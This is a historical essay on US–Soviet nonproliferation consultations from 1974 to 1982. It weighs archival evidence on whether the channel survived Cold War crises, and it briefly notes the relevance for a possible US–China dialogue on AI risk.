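# US–Soviet nonproliferation talks in the early 1980s, and whether a US–China channel on AI risk could be protected in the same way

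## What the consultations were and what they had to survive

From the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, American and Soviet officials met to discuss how to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. These consultations were separate from the better-known negotiations over the two powers' own missiles and bombers. The officials met in Washington or Moscow, or in Vienna alongside meetings of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. They compared policies more than they drafted texts. The agenda that American diplomats proposed for a round in late 1982 ended with a review of agreements and disagreements and a decision on the next meeting, and it included nothing for signature.

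The usual account of how often the two sides met comes from William Potter, an American scholar who began writing on the subject in the early 1980s. In a 2009 essay published by the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, he wrote that the consultations took place every six months, at ambassadorial level, from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s. In their joint statement at the 1985 Geneva summit (Reagan Library text), Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called the consultations regular, "businesslike and constructive", and said they intended to continue them.

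Neither source lists the meeting dates, and a summary written twenty years later or a communiqué polished by both delegations could easily omit a missed year. In December 1981 and again in October 1982, the State Department was cabling its Moscow embassy about arranging the next round. This may have been ordinary scheduling or a break in the six-month schedule, and only a meeting-by-meeting chronology can settle which.

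### The rules the two sides were trying to uphold

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country that joins promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check. The National Research Council's *Overcoming Impediments to U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) explains that, in return, the nuclear-weapon states must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament and help with civil nuclear energy. In the early 1980s India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa were outside the treaty, as were France and China, which already had the weapons. Bringing more countries in was a natural subject for the consultations.

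The offer of civil nuclear help creates a difficulty because some of the technology that fuels a power station can also supply material for a bomb. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to a few per cent for reactor fuel, and the same kind of plant can enrich it further, to weapons grade. The reactor itself provides a second route, because it turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel.

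The IAEA addresses this with safeguards. Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare those accounts with what they find, using seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Safeguards are meant to detect a diversion to weapons early enough for other governments to react, but inspectors have no power to stop one. A non-nuclear member of the NPT must place all its nuclear material under safeguards, while a country outside the treaty may admit inspectors to one reactor and build another that they never see.

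Under nuclear export controls, supplier governments agree on a trigger list of goods, such as reactors, nuclear fuel and reprocessing equipment, whose sale triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. Two groups of exporters, the Zangger Committee (dating from 1971) and the London suppliers' group, maintained such rules. The London group began meeting in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test, and later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, were harder to control because a ban would also affect factories that had nothing to do with weapons.

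The two superpowers needed each other to make safeguards effective. If one supplier insists on safeguards and another does not, the buyer goes to the second, and the first loses a sale without preventing anything. Washington and Moscow each supplied nuclear technology, and each had allies that did so or might. An understanding between them could not close the market to a determined buyer, but without one there would have been a very large gap in the rules.

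### What went wrong between the superpowers

The consultations began during détente, the relaxation of tension that followed the 1972 Moscow summit. They are interesting mainly for what happened after détente ended.

- December 1979: Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Détente had been eroding since 1975, and *Geneva Summit 1985* dates its collapse to the aftermath of the occupation.
- January 1980: President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put aside SALT II, the treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers that he and Leonid Brezhnev had signed in Vienna the previous June. The Senate never ratified it.
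- December 1981: Poland's communist government declared martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. Reagan held Moscow partly responsible and imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union as well as on Poland.
- September 1983: A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. George Shultz, the secretary of state, kept an appointment with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Madrid a week later. A further meeting planned for New York fell through, according to a newspaper report of that December in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive.
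- November 1983: The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on medium-range missiles as the first new American missiles arrived in Western Europe. The talks on long-range weapons lapsed two weeks later.

In the first four cases it was mainly Washington that was looking for things to cancel, while in the last it was Moscow. A channel that lasted through the whole period therefore needed protection in both capitals, though not necessarily for the same reasons. The walkout also left the longest gap. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documents on those years recounts that Shultz and Gromyko agreed on new arms negotiations only in January 1985. The talks began that March.

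### Three tests of insulation

Scholars often use metaphors to describe the consultations. Semenov (2025), in *Dialogue on Nuclear Nonproliferation under Trump Administration*, calls nonproliferation and arms control a mostly "insulated area of cooperation" and repeats Gromyko's remark that nonproliferation would remain the one "silk thread" between the two capitals. Potter and Sarah Bidgood, in War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* (2018), describe the cooperation as largely immune to the political tensions around it. Claims like these are hard to test, because a missed meeting might show that the insulation had failed or only that it was imperfect. Three tests make the idea specific enough to be disproved.

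One sign that a channel is protected is that its meetings continue when others are cancelled. During the airliner crisis, Washington dropped the renewal of an agreement on transport cooperation, discussions about opening consulates in Kiev and New York, and negotiations on cultural exchanges, according to the State Department's strategy paper in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume IV*. Yet the Geneva arms talks went on. An outline for Reagan's public statement, in the Reagan Library's *KAL (Korean Airlines) (1)* folder, couples the sanctions with a promise to continue arms reduction negotiations. If the consultations also met in the autumn of 1983, that would show only that they were as protected as the arms talks, which were not insulated from politics. Meeting in 1984, when the arms talks had stopped, would be much stronger evidence.

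Another test is whether either government subjects the channel to linkage, which means making progress or contact on one issue depend on the other side's behaviour on another. Carter did this with SALT II when he set aside a missile treaty because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. For the consultations, linkage would mean the United States refusing to discuss safeguards until Soviet troops left Afghanistan, or the Soviet Union refusing to meet until the new missiles left Europe. An explicit condition of that kind would probably leave a trace in the diplomatic record. But a government can also let a channel go quiet without giving a reason, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from a scheduling problem.

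The hardest test to apply is whether the meetings change what either side does. In December 1981, for example, the United States wanted the Soviet Union to take back spent fuel from a research reactor at Tajura in Libya. If Soviet officials had done so because Americans pressed the point in a consultation, the channel would have affected Soviet conduct, but not if they had been going to take the fuel back anyway. The same doubt applies throughout this history, because two governments with similar interests will often behave alike whether or not their ambassadors meet. In his 2009 essay for the PIR Center, Potter recalls being struck in the 1980s by how far American and Soviet export policies had evolved in similar directions.

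So a channel that survives has not necessarily achieved anything. It may even survive because it achieves little, because cancelling a meeting at which two delegations read out familiar positions hurts nobody and is therefore a poor sanction. A channel may also produce one useful result and then be ended by the next crisis. The difference between survival and achievement matters for any US–China channel on artificial intelligence, because it would be much easier to count the meetings than to establish whether they affected either country's conduct.

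Potter takes roughly a middle position. He claims that without a regular forum the two governments exchange less information and coordinate their policies less well, but he does not think that regular consultations ensure cooperation on difficult cases. *End of an Era* (Bidgood and Potter, 2021) also argues that when officials stop meeting at the working level, they lose the personal relationships and trust on which later negotiations draw, and the risk of miscalculation rises. If that is right, an uneventful meeting still has some value, but the third test will tend to miss it because it would show up years later and in a different negotiation.

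### What the evidence consists of

The closest evidence is American diplomatic traffic, which is only partly available. The State Department publishes its historical documents in the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. For the Carter years, the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI*, has a section on nonproliferation and safeguards. The matching documents for the Reagan years belong in a volume that was still awaiting clearance in 2026, according to the Office's *Ronald Reagan Administration (1981–1989)* list. Some material appears elsewhere in the series. The Office's *Index* to the volume on Soviet relations from January 1983 to March 1985 lists sixteen documents under nuclear nonproliferation, but most of that volume covers other subjects.

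Otherwise, historians depend on what turns up in individual files. The cables of December 1981 and October 1982 are in the Reagan Library's folder *Nuclear – Soviet Union*, among papers about nuclear testing. The folder's withdrawal sheet also lists a cable of 14 August 1982, which reviewers declined to release in 2011. It may or may not concern the consultations. Both released cables are instructions to the American ambassador, so they are good evidence of what Washington wanted to raise but weaker evidence of what anyone said at the consultations. Officials writing secretly to a colleague had less reason to flatter the other side than they would have had in a joint communiqué, so when they credited Moscow with restraint in its nuclear exports, they probably believed it.

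The evidence also includes participants' recollections, above all those of Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who worked on the NPT in the 1960s, export controls in the 1970s and the treaty's 1985 review conference. In their War on the Rocks article, Potter and Bidgood use his tribute to George Bunn, an American counterpart, as evidence that personal trust sustained the cooperation. Timerbaev was well placed to know, but he was remembering a friend, and a tribute is unlikely to describe the meetings that went badly.

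The main later study, Potter and Bidgood's *Once and Future Partners* (2018), examines seven cases of US–Soviet cooperation using declassified and newly digitised archives. On the Russian side, the PIR Center published *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2021), which its editors dedicated to Timerbaev and to the diplomats of both countries. The works in this literature are not fully independent of one another. Potter and Bidgood wrote theirs at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, which ran a joint project with the PIR Center on reinforcing US–Russian cooperation. Potter also wrote a preface to the Russian volume, and he and Bidgood thank Semenov as one of their former research assistants. These writers know the subject best, but they also openly want the cooperation to resume, which is a reason to check their broader statements about its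 resilience against the dates.

Most of the cases in these books are about cooperation in general, including drafting treaties, sharing intelligence and taking joint positions at the IAEA. The fact that Washington and Moscow voted the same way in Vienna does not show that the consultations were taking place, let alone that they led to the vote.

The Soviet side of the record is much thinner. American instructions are available for at least some rounds, but there is no comparable published run of Soviet instructions or reports. It is therefore harder to establish why Moscow kept coming to the meetings than that it did. The evidence for Soviet motives comes mostly from American diplomats' reports of what Soviet officials told them, or from memories written down long afterwards.

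## How regular talks began, 1974 to 1979

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device in what it called a peaceful explosion. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water. A month later Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy", as William Burr recounts in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Kissinger had been dismissive of the NPT until then, and he still did not think that stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons was mainly an American job. He told his staff that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States.

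Kissinger worried that the United States would look like "everyone's maiden aunt" if it pushed alone for stricter export rules. Potter and Bidgood, who quote the remark in War on the Rocks, write that his staff suggested signing up the Soviet Union first. On 2 August 1974, Kissinger decided to go ahead with a small group of nuclear exporters and to begin with Moscow and Paris.

### Bringing Moscow into the suppliers' group

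Robert Ingersoll, Kissinger's deputy, observed that Soviet policy on nuclear exports was at least as strict as American policy in every area. Aleksandr Kolbin traces this finding to a State Department telegram of October 1974 in his chapter of *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue*, edited by Orlov and Semenov (2021). American officials also noted that year that the Soviet Union could become a major exporter but had so far sold little. Moscow had therefore lost few sales by being strict, and nobody yet knew how it would behave if strictness meant losing more.

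Kissinger and Gromyko exchanged notes in August and September. That autumn Walter Stoessel, the American ambassador in Moscow, held consultations on export controls with Igor Morokhov, a senior official of the Soviet atomic energy committee. An American issues paper written afterwards, the Ford Library's *Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation*, describes what each side wanted. The Americans wanted to discuss only exports and to move quickly to a conference of several suppliers, because a US–Soviet deal would not bind the other suppliers. The Soviets were "strongly interested" in a wider agenda, including strategy for the NPT's review conference, how to get more countries into the treaty, and weaknesses in how the IAEA was run. Stoessel offered to take these up in other forums, and the Soviets reluctantly agreed.

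So the first push for broad bilateral talks came at least partly from Moscow. The subjects that Stoessel put off in 1974 were much the same as those the two governments discussed in their later consultations. This suggests that Moscow did more than tolerate talks offered by Washington.

By December 1974 the Soviet Union had agreed to attend a suppliers' conference. France, which feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, did not agree until the following April. To persuade France, Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in confidence. The seven founders (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan) first met in London in April 1975.

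Their main dispute was over full-scope safeguards, a rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear plants to inspection, including any it built itself. Canada wanted the rule. The original US proposal had included a similar one, but France refused and Kissinger would not risk losing the French. The guidelines agreed that November came with a trigger list and called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. George Vest, the State Department official who handled the negotiations, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing a weapon with its own technology.

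When the Carter administration took up full-scope safeguards in 1977, France and West Germany resisted, while the Soviets supported the Americans. In February 1978 Morokhov urged the Americans to act jointly with the Soviets to get the rule adopted. British files from that year, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 21-25 from FCO 66/1098* (2023), also record that Moscow wanted the group to continue and to agree on full-scope safeguards. But the members could not reach agreement, and the group stopped meeting in 1978 and did not resume until after the Gulf War. Losing one of their regular meeting places probably made the bilateral channel more useful to American and Soviet officials, though this is only an inference from the dates.

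### Nye's account of Carter's policy

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, joined the State Department in 1977 to run nonproliferation policy and had left by the spring of 1979. He described the work in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye* (1987). Carter decided that the United States would not reprocess spent fuel at home, even though industry had partly built a plant in South Carolina, because it could hardly ask other countries to give up what it was doing itself. The policy put the United States at odds mainly with its friends. Japan was about to open a reprocessing plant for which it needed American permission, West Germany had sold enrichment and reprocessing plants to Brazil, and France had agreed to sell a reprocessing plant to Pakistan.

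By contrast, Nye recalled that the Soviets "cooperated quite well" in the suppliers' group. He thought they might have held out longer for full-scope safeguards, whereas the Americans knew that France would never agree and preferred a compromise.

In *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime*, a journal article published soon after he left office, Nye (1981) warned readers that he had been responsible for much of the policy he was discussing. His claims about what the policy achieved therefore call for caution, including his belief that intelligence he showed a French official in July 1977 did more than American pressure to change the French position on Pakistan. His involvement matters less for his remarks about the Soviets, since praising Moscow did little for his own reputation. His memory for dates was also imperfect. He placed the agreement on the suppliers' guidelines in September 1977,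 but the group had settled them in November 1975 and agreed in September 1977 to let the IAEA publish them.

Washington and Moscow also put some joint pressure on West Germany over its sale to Brazil. In 1977 the Soviet ambassador in Bonn, Valentin Falin, advised the West Germans to take the American objections seriously. Moscow wanted this kept quiet so that developing countries would not see it as helping the Americans to keep technology from them. Kolbin, relying on a report by Brazil's ambassador in Bonn, says that Moscow also hoped to improve the prospects for SALT II. A Brazilian diplomat was not the best source on Soviet motives, but if the report is right, Moscow was using help on nonproliferation to make progress in the missile talks. This was a friendly form of linkage, but it meant that the help could stop if the missile talks failed.

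### The Kalahari test site, August 1977

The best-known piece of joint work began in August 1977, when the Soviet government told Washington that South Africa was building a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert and asked the United States to intervene. The Americans found the site with their own satellite. The United States and its Western allies then pressed South Africa to confirm that its nuclear programme was peaceful. South Africa did so and halted its preparations for a test.

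There is good evidence for several of these steps. Nye, who was in office at the time, confirmed the Soviet tip, the American satellite check and the "very strong representations" to South Africa. Kolbin also cites a letter from that year in which Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, discussed the American response to a Soviet message on South Africa.

It is less certain how the Soviets knew where to look. Potter and Bidgood think a Soviet spy in the South African Navy tipped Moscow off, but they hedge this with "as best we can reconstruct" and "most probably". Nye mentioned only Soviet satellites. Both accounts could be true, since the Soviets could have used a spy's report to decide where to point a satellite's camera. South Africa stopped after the other governments intervened, and it is fairly safe to infer that it stopped because they did, but the loss of secrecy might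 have been enough by itself.

The two superpowers had prevented a test, which would have been a public shock and might have encouraged others, but they had not stopped the programme. South Africa's assurance was worthless, and the country went on to build six nuclear bombs.

Both governments took risks to get this far. Moscow might have exposed an intelligence source, while Washington confronted a government whose forces it was backing against Cuban and Soviet-supported troops in Angola. Potter and Bidgood believe that the episode made the two sides more inclined to work together. That is plausible, but the regular consultations do not explain the episode itself, because the warning came as a message from one government to the other, four months before the earliest clear round of consultations under Carter. The two governments could share urgent news about a third country without a standing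 forum, at least when both wanted to act on it.

### Peaceful explosions and radiological weapons

Two other negotiations brought American and Soviet specialists together for long periods. One concerned peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use to dig canals or reservoirs and extract gas and oil. By Potter and Bidgood's count, the United States carried out 27 tests to study the idea but never put it into practice. The Soviet Union set off 122 such explosions, some of which put out fires at gas wells. A peaceful explosion differs from a weapons test only in its purpose, which was a problem for any limit on testing and, as India had just shown, for nonproliferation.

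The talks opened in Moscow in October 1974, around the same time as Stoessel's consultations on exports, and he reported on both. According to the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*, the first round lasted a month, and the second, in February and March 1975, lasted nearly six weeks. The two governments concluded a treaty in 1976.

Five days after the second round ended, the Soviet diplomat Georgy Korniyenko proposed to Stoessel over lunch that, before the NPT review conference met in May, the two governments announce that the talks were going well. Stoessel was noncommittal, according to his report of the lunch, the State Department's *130. Telegram 4245 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Korniyenko's proposal suggests that Moscow wanted progress to show the treaty's other members at the conference.

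The other negotiation was about radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union had proposed a ban on all new weapons of mass destruction. American officials thought this was so vague that it might cover "the jaw-bone of an ass", and offered a narrower ban on radiological weapons instead. Experts from both countries wrote a joint draft over two years, despite a quarrel about American plans to deploy the neutron bomb. They defended it together in the UN's disarmament forum in Geneva against governments that wanted to widen it or doubted it was worth having. The draft never became a treaty and had dropped off the agenda by the 1990s.

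Potter and Bidgood argue that the extended contact made other negotiations easier, and the diplomatic record contains one example. In late 1977 Morokhov was in Geneva to negotiate a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The Americans knew he also dealt with nonproliferation, so they used his visit to discuss that too.

### The first rounds of the consultations

The meetings took place on 15 and 16 December 1977. Paul Warnke, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American side and described the meetings in the State Department's *360. Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. Warnke began by asking whether Moscow would sign a protocol to the treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America. Morokhov answered, then complained at length about safeguards. He said that Western European countries were resisting IAEA inspection, that the IAEA's safeguards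 department was badly run, and that the American and Soviet missions in Vienna did not coordinate. An American expert, John Boright, spent that evening discussing the technical issues with two of Morokhov's colleagues. By the end of the second day, Warnke had agreed that the two missions should consult.

Whether these were the first consultations depends on the definition. Stoessel and Morokhov had met bilaterally in 1974, when American and Soviet diplomats at the IAEA were already in frequent contact. But the 1974 talks were meant to prepare a conference, and Washington deliberately kept them narrow. In December 1977 the two sides discussed nonproliferation generally and arranged to continue.

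A quick follow-up came on 3 February 1978, when Morokhov, at Soviet request, read Warnke a paper, which Warnke passed on in the State Department's *363. Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. In it the Soviet government said that the missions in Vienna had begun to cooperate more and had together moved the IAEA's leadership in the right direction. It also credited the consultations with a decision that Rudolf Rometsch, the head of safeguards, would leave in May.

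If true, this would be early evidence that the talks changed something, but there are reasons for doubt. The American mission had reported on 14 December, the day before the Geneva meetings began, that the IAEA was already trying to tighten safeguards in response to American initiatives. Warnke had spoken in December about finding a successor "when Mr. Rometsch leaves", which suggests that people already expected Rometsch to go. In March, Alexander Bessmertnykh, a counsellor at the Soviet embassy in Washington, complained that Warnke had given Morokhov no substantive answer on Western Europe and that the Americans had kept silent about it at the IAEA's February board meeting. Cooperation in Vienna may well have improved, but the Soviets were not getting everything they thought they had been promised.

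Bessmertnykh made his complaint to Philip Farley, whose reply changed who led the talks. According to the State Department's *367. Memorandum of Conversation*, Farley said that Warnke was not directly involved in safeguards and that Gerard Smith was the person to speak to. Smith was Carter's special representative on nonproliferation and the American representative to the IAEA, and he had led the American side in the first strategic arms talks under Nixon. Farley said that either he or Smith would attend the April board meeting and would be happy to see the Soviets there.

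Moving the channel to Smith meant that talks could be scheduled around meetings of the IAEA's board. In December their timing had depended on a test-ban negotiation that might stall or end. The board met several times a year whatever the state of US–Soviet relations, and both governments would send people anyway, so neither had to propose a special trip or explain one to its critics. Later consultations did take place alongside board meetings, according to a State Department cable in the Reagan Library.

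The early contacts do not quite fit Potter's six-month schedule. Between December 1977 and March 1978 the two sides were in touch every few weeks, through an ambassador or an embassy counsellor, because they had a particular dispute to settle. The six-month pattern may have come later, or Potter may have been counting only the formal rounds.

In June 1979 Carter and Brezhnev included a passage on nonproliferation in their communiqué from the Vienna summit, and the American and Soviet governors at the IAEA jointly asked the agency to send the passage to all its members, according to the IAEA's *Excerpt from the Joint USA-USSR Communiqué*. Pakistan was by then the most urgent case. American officials had discovered in early 1978 that it was trying to build an enrichment plant. In November 1979 Korniyenko told the American ambassador, Thomas Watson, that Moscow had questioned Pakistan's leaders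 about their nuclear programme and was ready to keep cooperating with Washington, according to the State Department's *79. Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

When the United States consulted Britain about Pakistan, the British agreed with most of the American thinking but decided against approaching the Soviets. According to a Wilson Center summary of their reply, they were not sure that the Soviet Union's commitment to nonproliferation outweighed its political interests in Pakistan.

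## Interruption and revival after Afghanistan, 1980 to 1982

Within weeks of Korniyenko's assurance about Pakistan, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and Carter recalled Watson to Washington. The United States halted exports of grain and high technology to the Soviet Union and boycotted the Moscow Olympics, according to the History.com article *U.S.-Russia detente ends*. Pakistan's nuclear programme also became harder to discuss, because the United States now wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

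The two governments still talked about other things. On 3 January 1980, about a week after the invasion, a Soviet diplomat named Vasev brought the State Department a written reply on limiting medium-range missiles. He added that, in his personal view, the Americans seemed to be overreacting, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. In June the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, called on Carter's new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, who had recently met Gromyko in Vienna. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1980) records Dobrynin's report that Gromyko had found the Vienna meeting "a needed opening of a channel", which suggests that senior contact had been scarce that spring.

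### The 1980 review conference

The second conference to review the NPT opened in Geneva on 11 August 1980. It was awkward for the United States, because many developing countries resented a 1978 law that had tightened American nuclear exports. The CIA's *The NPT Review Conference*, written beforehand, noted that the Soviets had been "quietly supportive" of stricter export rules but sold so little outside their own bloc that they escaped most of the blame. It expected Moscow to be tempted to take advantage but to hold back, because the Soviets wanted the treaty to survive and could count on the United States taking most of the criticism anyway.

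The opening speeches supported this, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets, U.S. urge greater effort to restrict N-arms* (1980). Ralph Earle, the American delegate, asked treaty members to export nuclear equipment and know-how only under full IAEA safeguards. I. G. Morozov, the Soviet delegate (apparently not the Morokhov of the 1977 talks), favoured international or regional centres, under IAEA control, to process and store nuclear materials, including plutonium. Both delegations also claimed credit for progress on disarmament, including SALT II, which Carter had already shelved.

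By early September American officials judged the conference to be in "serious disarray". The non-aligned countries wanted a moratorium on nuclear testing, a working group on a complete test ban, and criticism of Israel and South Africa. At a White House meeting described in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, several officials leaned towards conceding the working group if the non-aligned countries dropped their other demands. The United States had always resisted discussing a test ban in such a large forum, partly because it feared that the Soviets would manipulate the argument over verification. The Americans therefore still distrusted the Soviets on a subject closely related to nonproliferation. The conference ended without an agreed declaration, and the CIA's *The 1985 NPT Review Conference* (1986) later attributed the near-deadlock to tension between rich and poor countries,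 not between Washington and Moscow.

None of these accounts mentions a private American–Soviet meeting on nonproliferation in 1980, in Geneva or elsewhere, and similar speeches don't prove coordination. There is therefore no firm basis for counting 1980 as a year in which the consultations took place. The delegations may well have exchanged views, though, and a conversation on the sidelines of an IAEA board meeting could have left little trace.

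### Moscow's proposals and Washington's slow reply

The earliest post-invasion round that can be dated took place in February 1981, alongside an IAEA board meeting in Vienna, about a month after Reagan took office. The Soviets brought detailed proposals for bringing more countries into the NPT, controlling nuclear exports and strengthening the IAEA. The Americans answered, but not in detail, and the Soviets later complained about the delay. This account comes entirely from the Reagan Library's telegram of 5 December 1981. The department that sent it had no obvious reason to invent a Soviet complaint about itself, and it conceded part of the complaint.

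Fourteen months after the invasion, Moscow was putting forward ideas and Washington was slow to respond. Some of the delay was normal for a new administration. Reagan did not issue his statement on nonproliferation policy until 16 July 1981, and the new ambassador to Moscow, Arthur Hartman, took up his post only on 26 October, according to the State Department's list of officials. Until July, American diplomats would have had trouble giving a detailed answer. The lack of a policy does not explain the next five months, when the consultations seem to have been a low priority.

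The subject still came up in the meantime between senior officials, who were mostly arguing about Poland and the Middle East. The Office of the Historian's index to its volume on Soviet relations from January 1981 to January 1983 lists two documents from the spring of 1981 under Indian nuclear capabilities. One is about talks between Dobrynin and Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, and the other is about talks in Moscow between the American diplomat Jack Matlock and Korniyenko. The index does not show who raised India or what they said about it.

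### The telegram of 5 December 1981

In December the State Department tried to make up for the delay. It asked Hartman to impress on the Soviets that cooperation on nonproliferation mattered politically as well as technically. He was to make the case directly to Gromyko, covering safeguards, exports and several difficult countries, and to propose a bilateral discussion at the IAEA board meeting in February 1982. The department hoped that technical talks would follow. It told Hartman that the two sides had consulted regularly "in the past", although the schedule of consultations was still running.

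The telegram ends with Haig's name, but State Department telegrams routinely went out over the secretary's name, so this doesn't prove that he took an interest. The official named in the classification line is John D. Scanlan. The White House's distribution code includes the letters PIPE, which probably stand for Richard Pipes, a historian on the National Security Council staff and one of the administration's firmest opponents of accommodation with Moscow. If so, the diplomats were not hiding this from the White House.

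Whether Hartman delivered the message is unknown. He had very little time to do so before relations got worse, because Poland declared martial law eight days after his instructions. According to those instructions, guidance on other issues would follow, so he was evidently meant to raise nonproliferation in a wider conversation with Gromyko for which he was not yet fully briefed.

The only Hartman–Gromyko conversation in the Office of the Historian's index appears to date from that autumn, before the telegram. Hartman saw Korniyenko after martial law, and the index links that meeting to Poland, Afghanistan, Cuba and Nicaragua. For Haig's meeting with Gromyko in January 1982, it lists Pakistan but not nonproliferation. These entries may suggest that the message was not delivered, but most of the nonproliferation papers belong in the volume still awaiting clearance, and Hartman or a deputy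 could have delivered it without the index showing it.

The discussion planned for February 1982 is no better documented. The department had not asked the Soviets to agree to it before 5 December, and the plan depended at least partly on an approach that may never have happened. But two delegates already in Vienna for the board meeting could have held it over lunch out of habit.

There are firmer signs of activity by the summer. On 30 June 1982 the State Department sent its Moscow embassy talking points for a conversation with Davydov of the USA Institute, a Soviet research institute that studied the United States. The department explained that it had based most of the nonproliferation points on material "prepared for discussion with Morozov" alongside the IAEA board's recent meeting. This was presumably the same Morozov who had spoken in Geneva in 1980. The telegram, released as the CIA's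 *Response to USA Institute on Proposed Arms Control Topics* (1982), shows that Washington expected to hold this discussion about six months after martial law, but does not confirm that it took place.

The same telegram indicates that one contact did happen. The United States had given the Soviet Union and the other suppliers an informal paper proposing that they all require full-scope safeguards before any significant new nuclear supply. The department also wanted to sound out Davydov about areas where the two governments might cooperate, though it insisted that he was not an official channel. These were small steps, and sending a paper to a group of suppliers is not a bilateral consultation. But a government that had decided to punish Moscow by refusing to discuss nonproliferation would have been very unlikely to take them.

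### From New York to the October proposal

George Shultz replaced Haig in July 1982. He met Gromyko in New York on 28 September and 4 October, according to the Wilson Center's *CPSU Memorandum, Information on Talks between Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei A. Gromyko* (1982). In the Soviet account, the Americans offered no new thinking on Afghanistan, and it was doubtful that Shultz meant what he said about dialogue between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

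Nonproliferation probably came up at the second of these meetings, on 4 October. The Office of the Historian's index lists the subject in two papers that seem to have been written before the meetings and in the two documents on the 4 October conversation, but not in the record of 28 September. Shultz also did not mention it in his report to Reagan on the 28 September meeting. This suggests that American officials had listed nonproliferation as a subject to raise with Gromyko, and that Shultz or Gromyko then raised it on 4 October.

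A little over three weeks later, on 28 October, the State Department told Hartman by telegram that it was now ready to approach the Soviets about "arranging bilateral non-proliferation consultations". He was to propose two or three days of meetings in Washington, from 14 to 16 December. The telegram refers only to messages from Hartman's own embassy. The dates suggest that the decision could have resulted from an understanding between Shultz and Gromyko, but the telegram does not mention one.

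This was a bigger undertaking than the discussion planned for February. The department took up Hartman's suggestion of a long list of topics, divided between full sessions and working groups. It also agreed that the embassy should take part, and proposed that Mike Joyce, an embassy diplomat, come to Washington for the talks. Someone from the Soviet desk would then go with the experts to any later meeting in Moscow. These arrangements suggest that the department hoped to start a series of meetings. They also gave the regional diplomats, who were concerned with relations with Moscow as a whole, a bigger role in what had been largely a specialists' channel.

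The choice of Washington may have had a practical reason. In September the Americans had walked out of the IAEA's general conference after it rejected Israel's credentials, and they were reassessing their role in the agency. The reassessment was on the proposed agenda. The dispute over Israel had put American attendance at IAEA meetings in doubt. Because the consultations were tied to the IAEA calendar, officials could no longer rely on seeing the Soviets in Vienna.

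Richard Kennedy, Reagan's choice for the State Department's senior nonproliferation post, was to lead the American delegation. The Senate had not yet confirmed him, and his hearing was set for 7 December, a week before the proposed talks. Meanwhile, Brezhnev had died on 10 November and Yuri Andropov had succeeded him. Reagan went to the Soviet embassy to sign the book of condolences, and The Press' *The super-Powers edge into ’83* (1982) noted that he had already begun to tone down his attacks on communism. On 5 December William Clark, the national security adviser, held a White House meeting on what a participant quoted in the department's *Editorial Note* called "where we go from here with the Soviet Union".

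The atmosphere in December 1982 was therefore better than it had been a year earlier, and Moscow had asked for closer discussion in 1981, so the Soviets were likely to accept. But the October telegram is only a proposal. The department told Hartman that it would wait for the Soviet reaction before planning further, and the Reagan Library folder contains neither a reply nor a report of the talks.

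### Why linkage did not stop the talks

These approaches took place under an administration that openly favoured linkage. Linkage came up when Haig met Gromyko in September 1981 and again in June 1982. Haig, Pipes and Clark wrote memoranda about it in the spring of 1982, according to the Office of the Historian's index. From 30 December 1981, the United States also restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union because of Poland.

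The telegram of 5 December 1981 predates martial law, so it cannot show that Washington spared the consultations afterward, though it is often the most quotable evidence of goodwill in this period. The only relevant evidence is the preparations for Morozov in mid-1982 and the proposal that October.

Shultz explained the policy in his *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, the day after his first meeting with Gromyko. Gromyko had asked whether the United States wanted peaceful coexistence or confrontation. Shultz replied that Moscow had to choose, and blamed the state of relations on Soviet conduct in Poland, Afghanistan and elsewhere. He told Gromyko that if that conduct changed, "there may be a basis for mutually beneficial agreements". He also said that the United States was serious about the arms talks already under way in Geneva, and Gromyko agreed that they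 were proceeding in a businesslike way.

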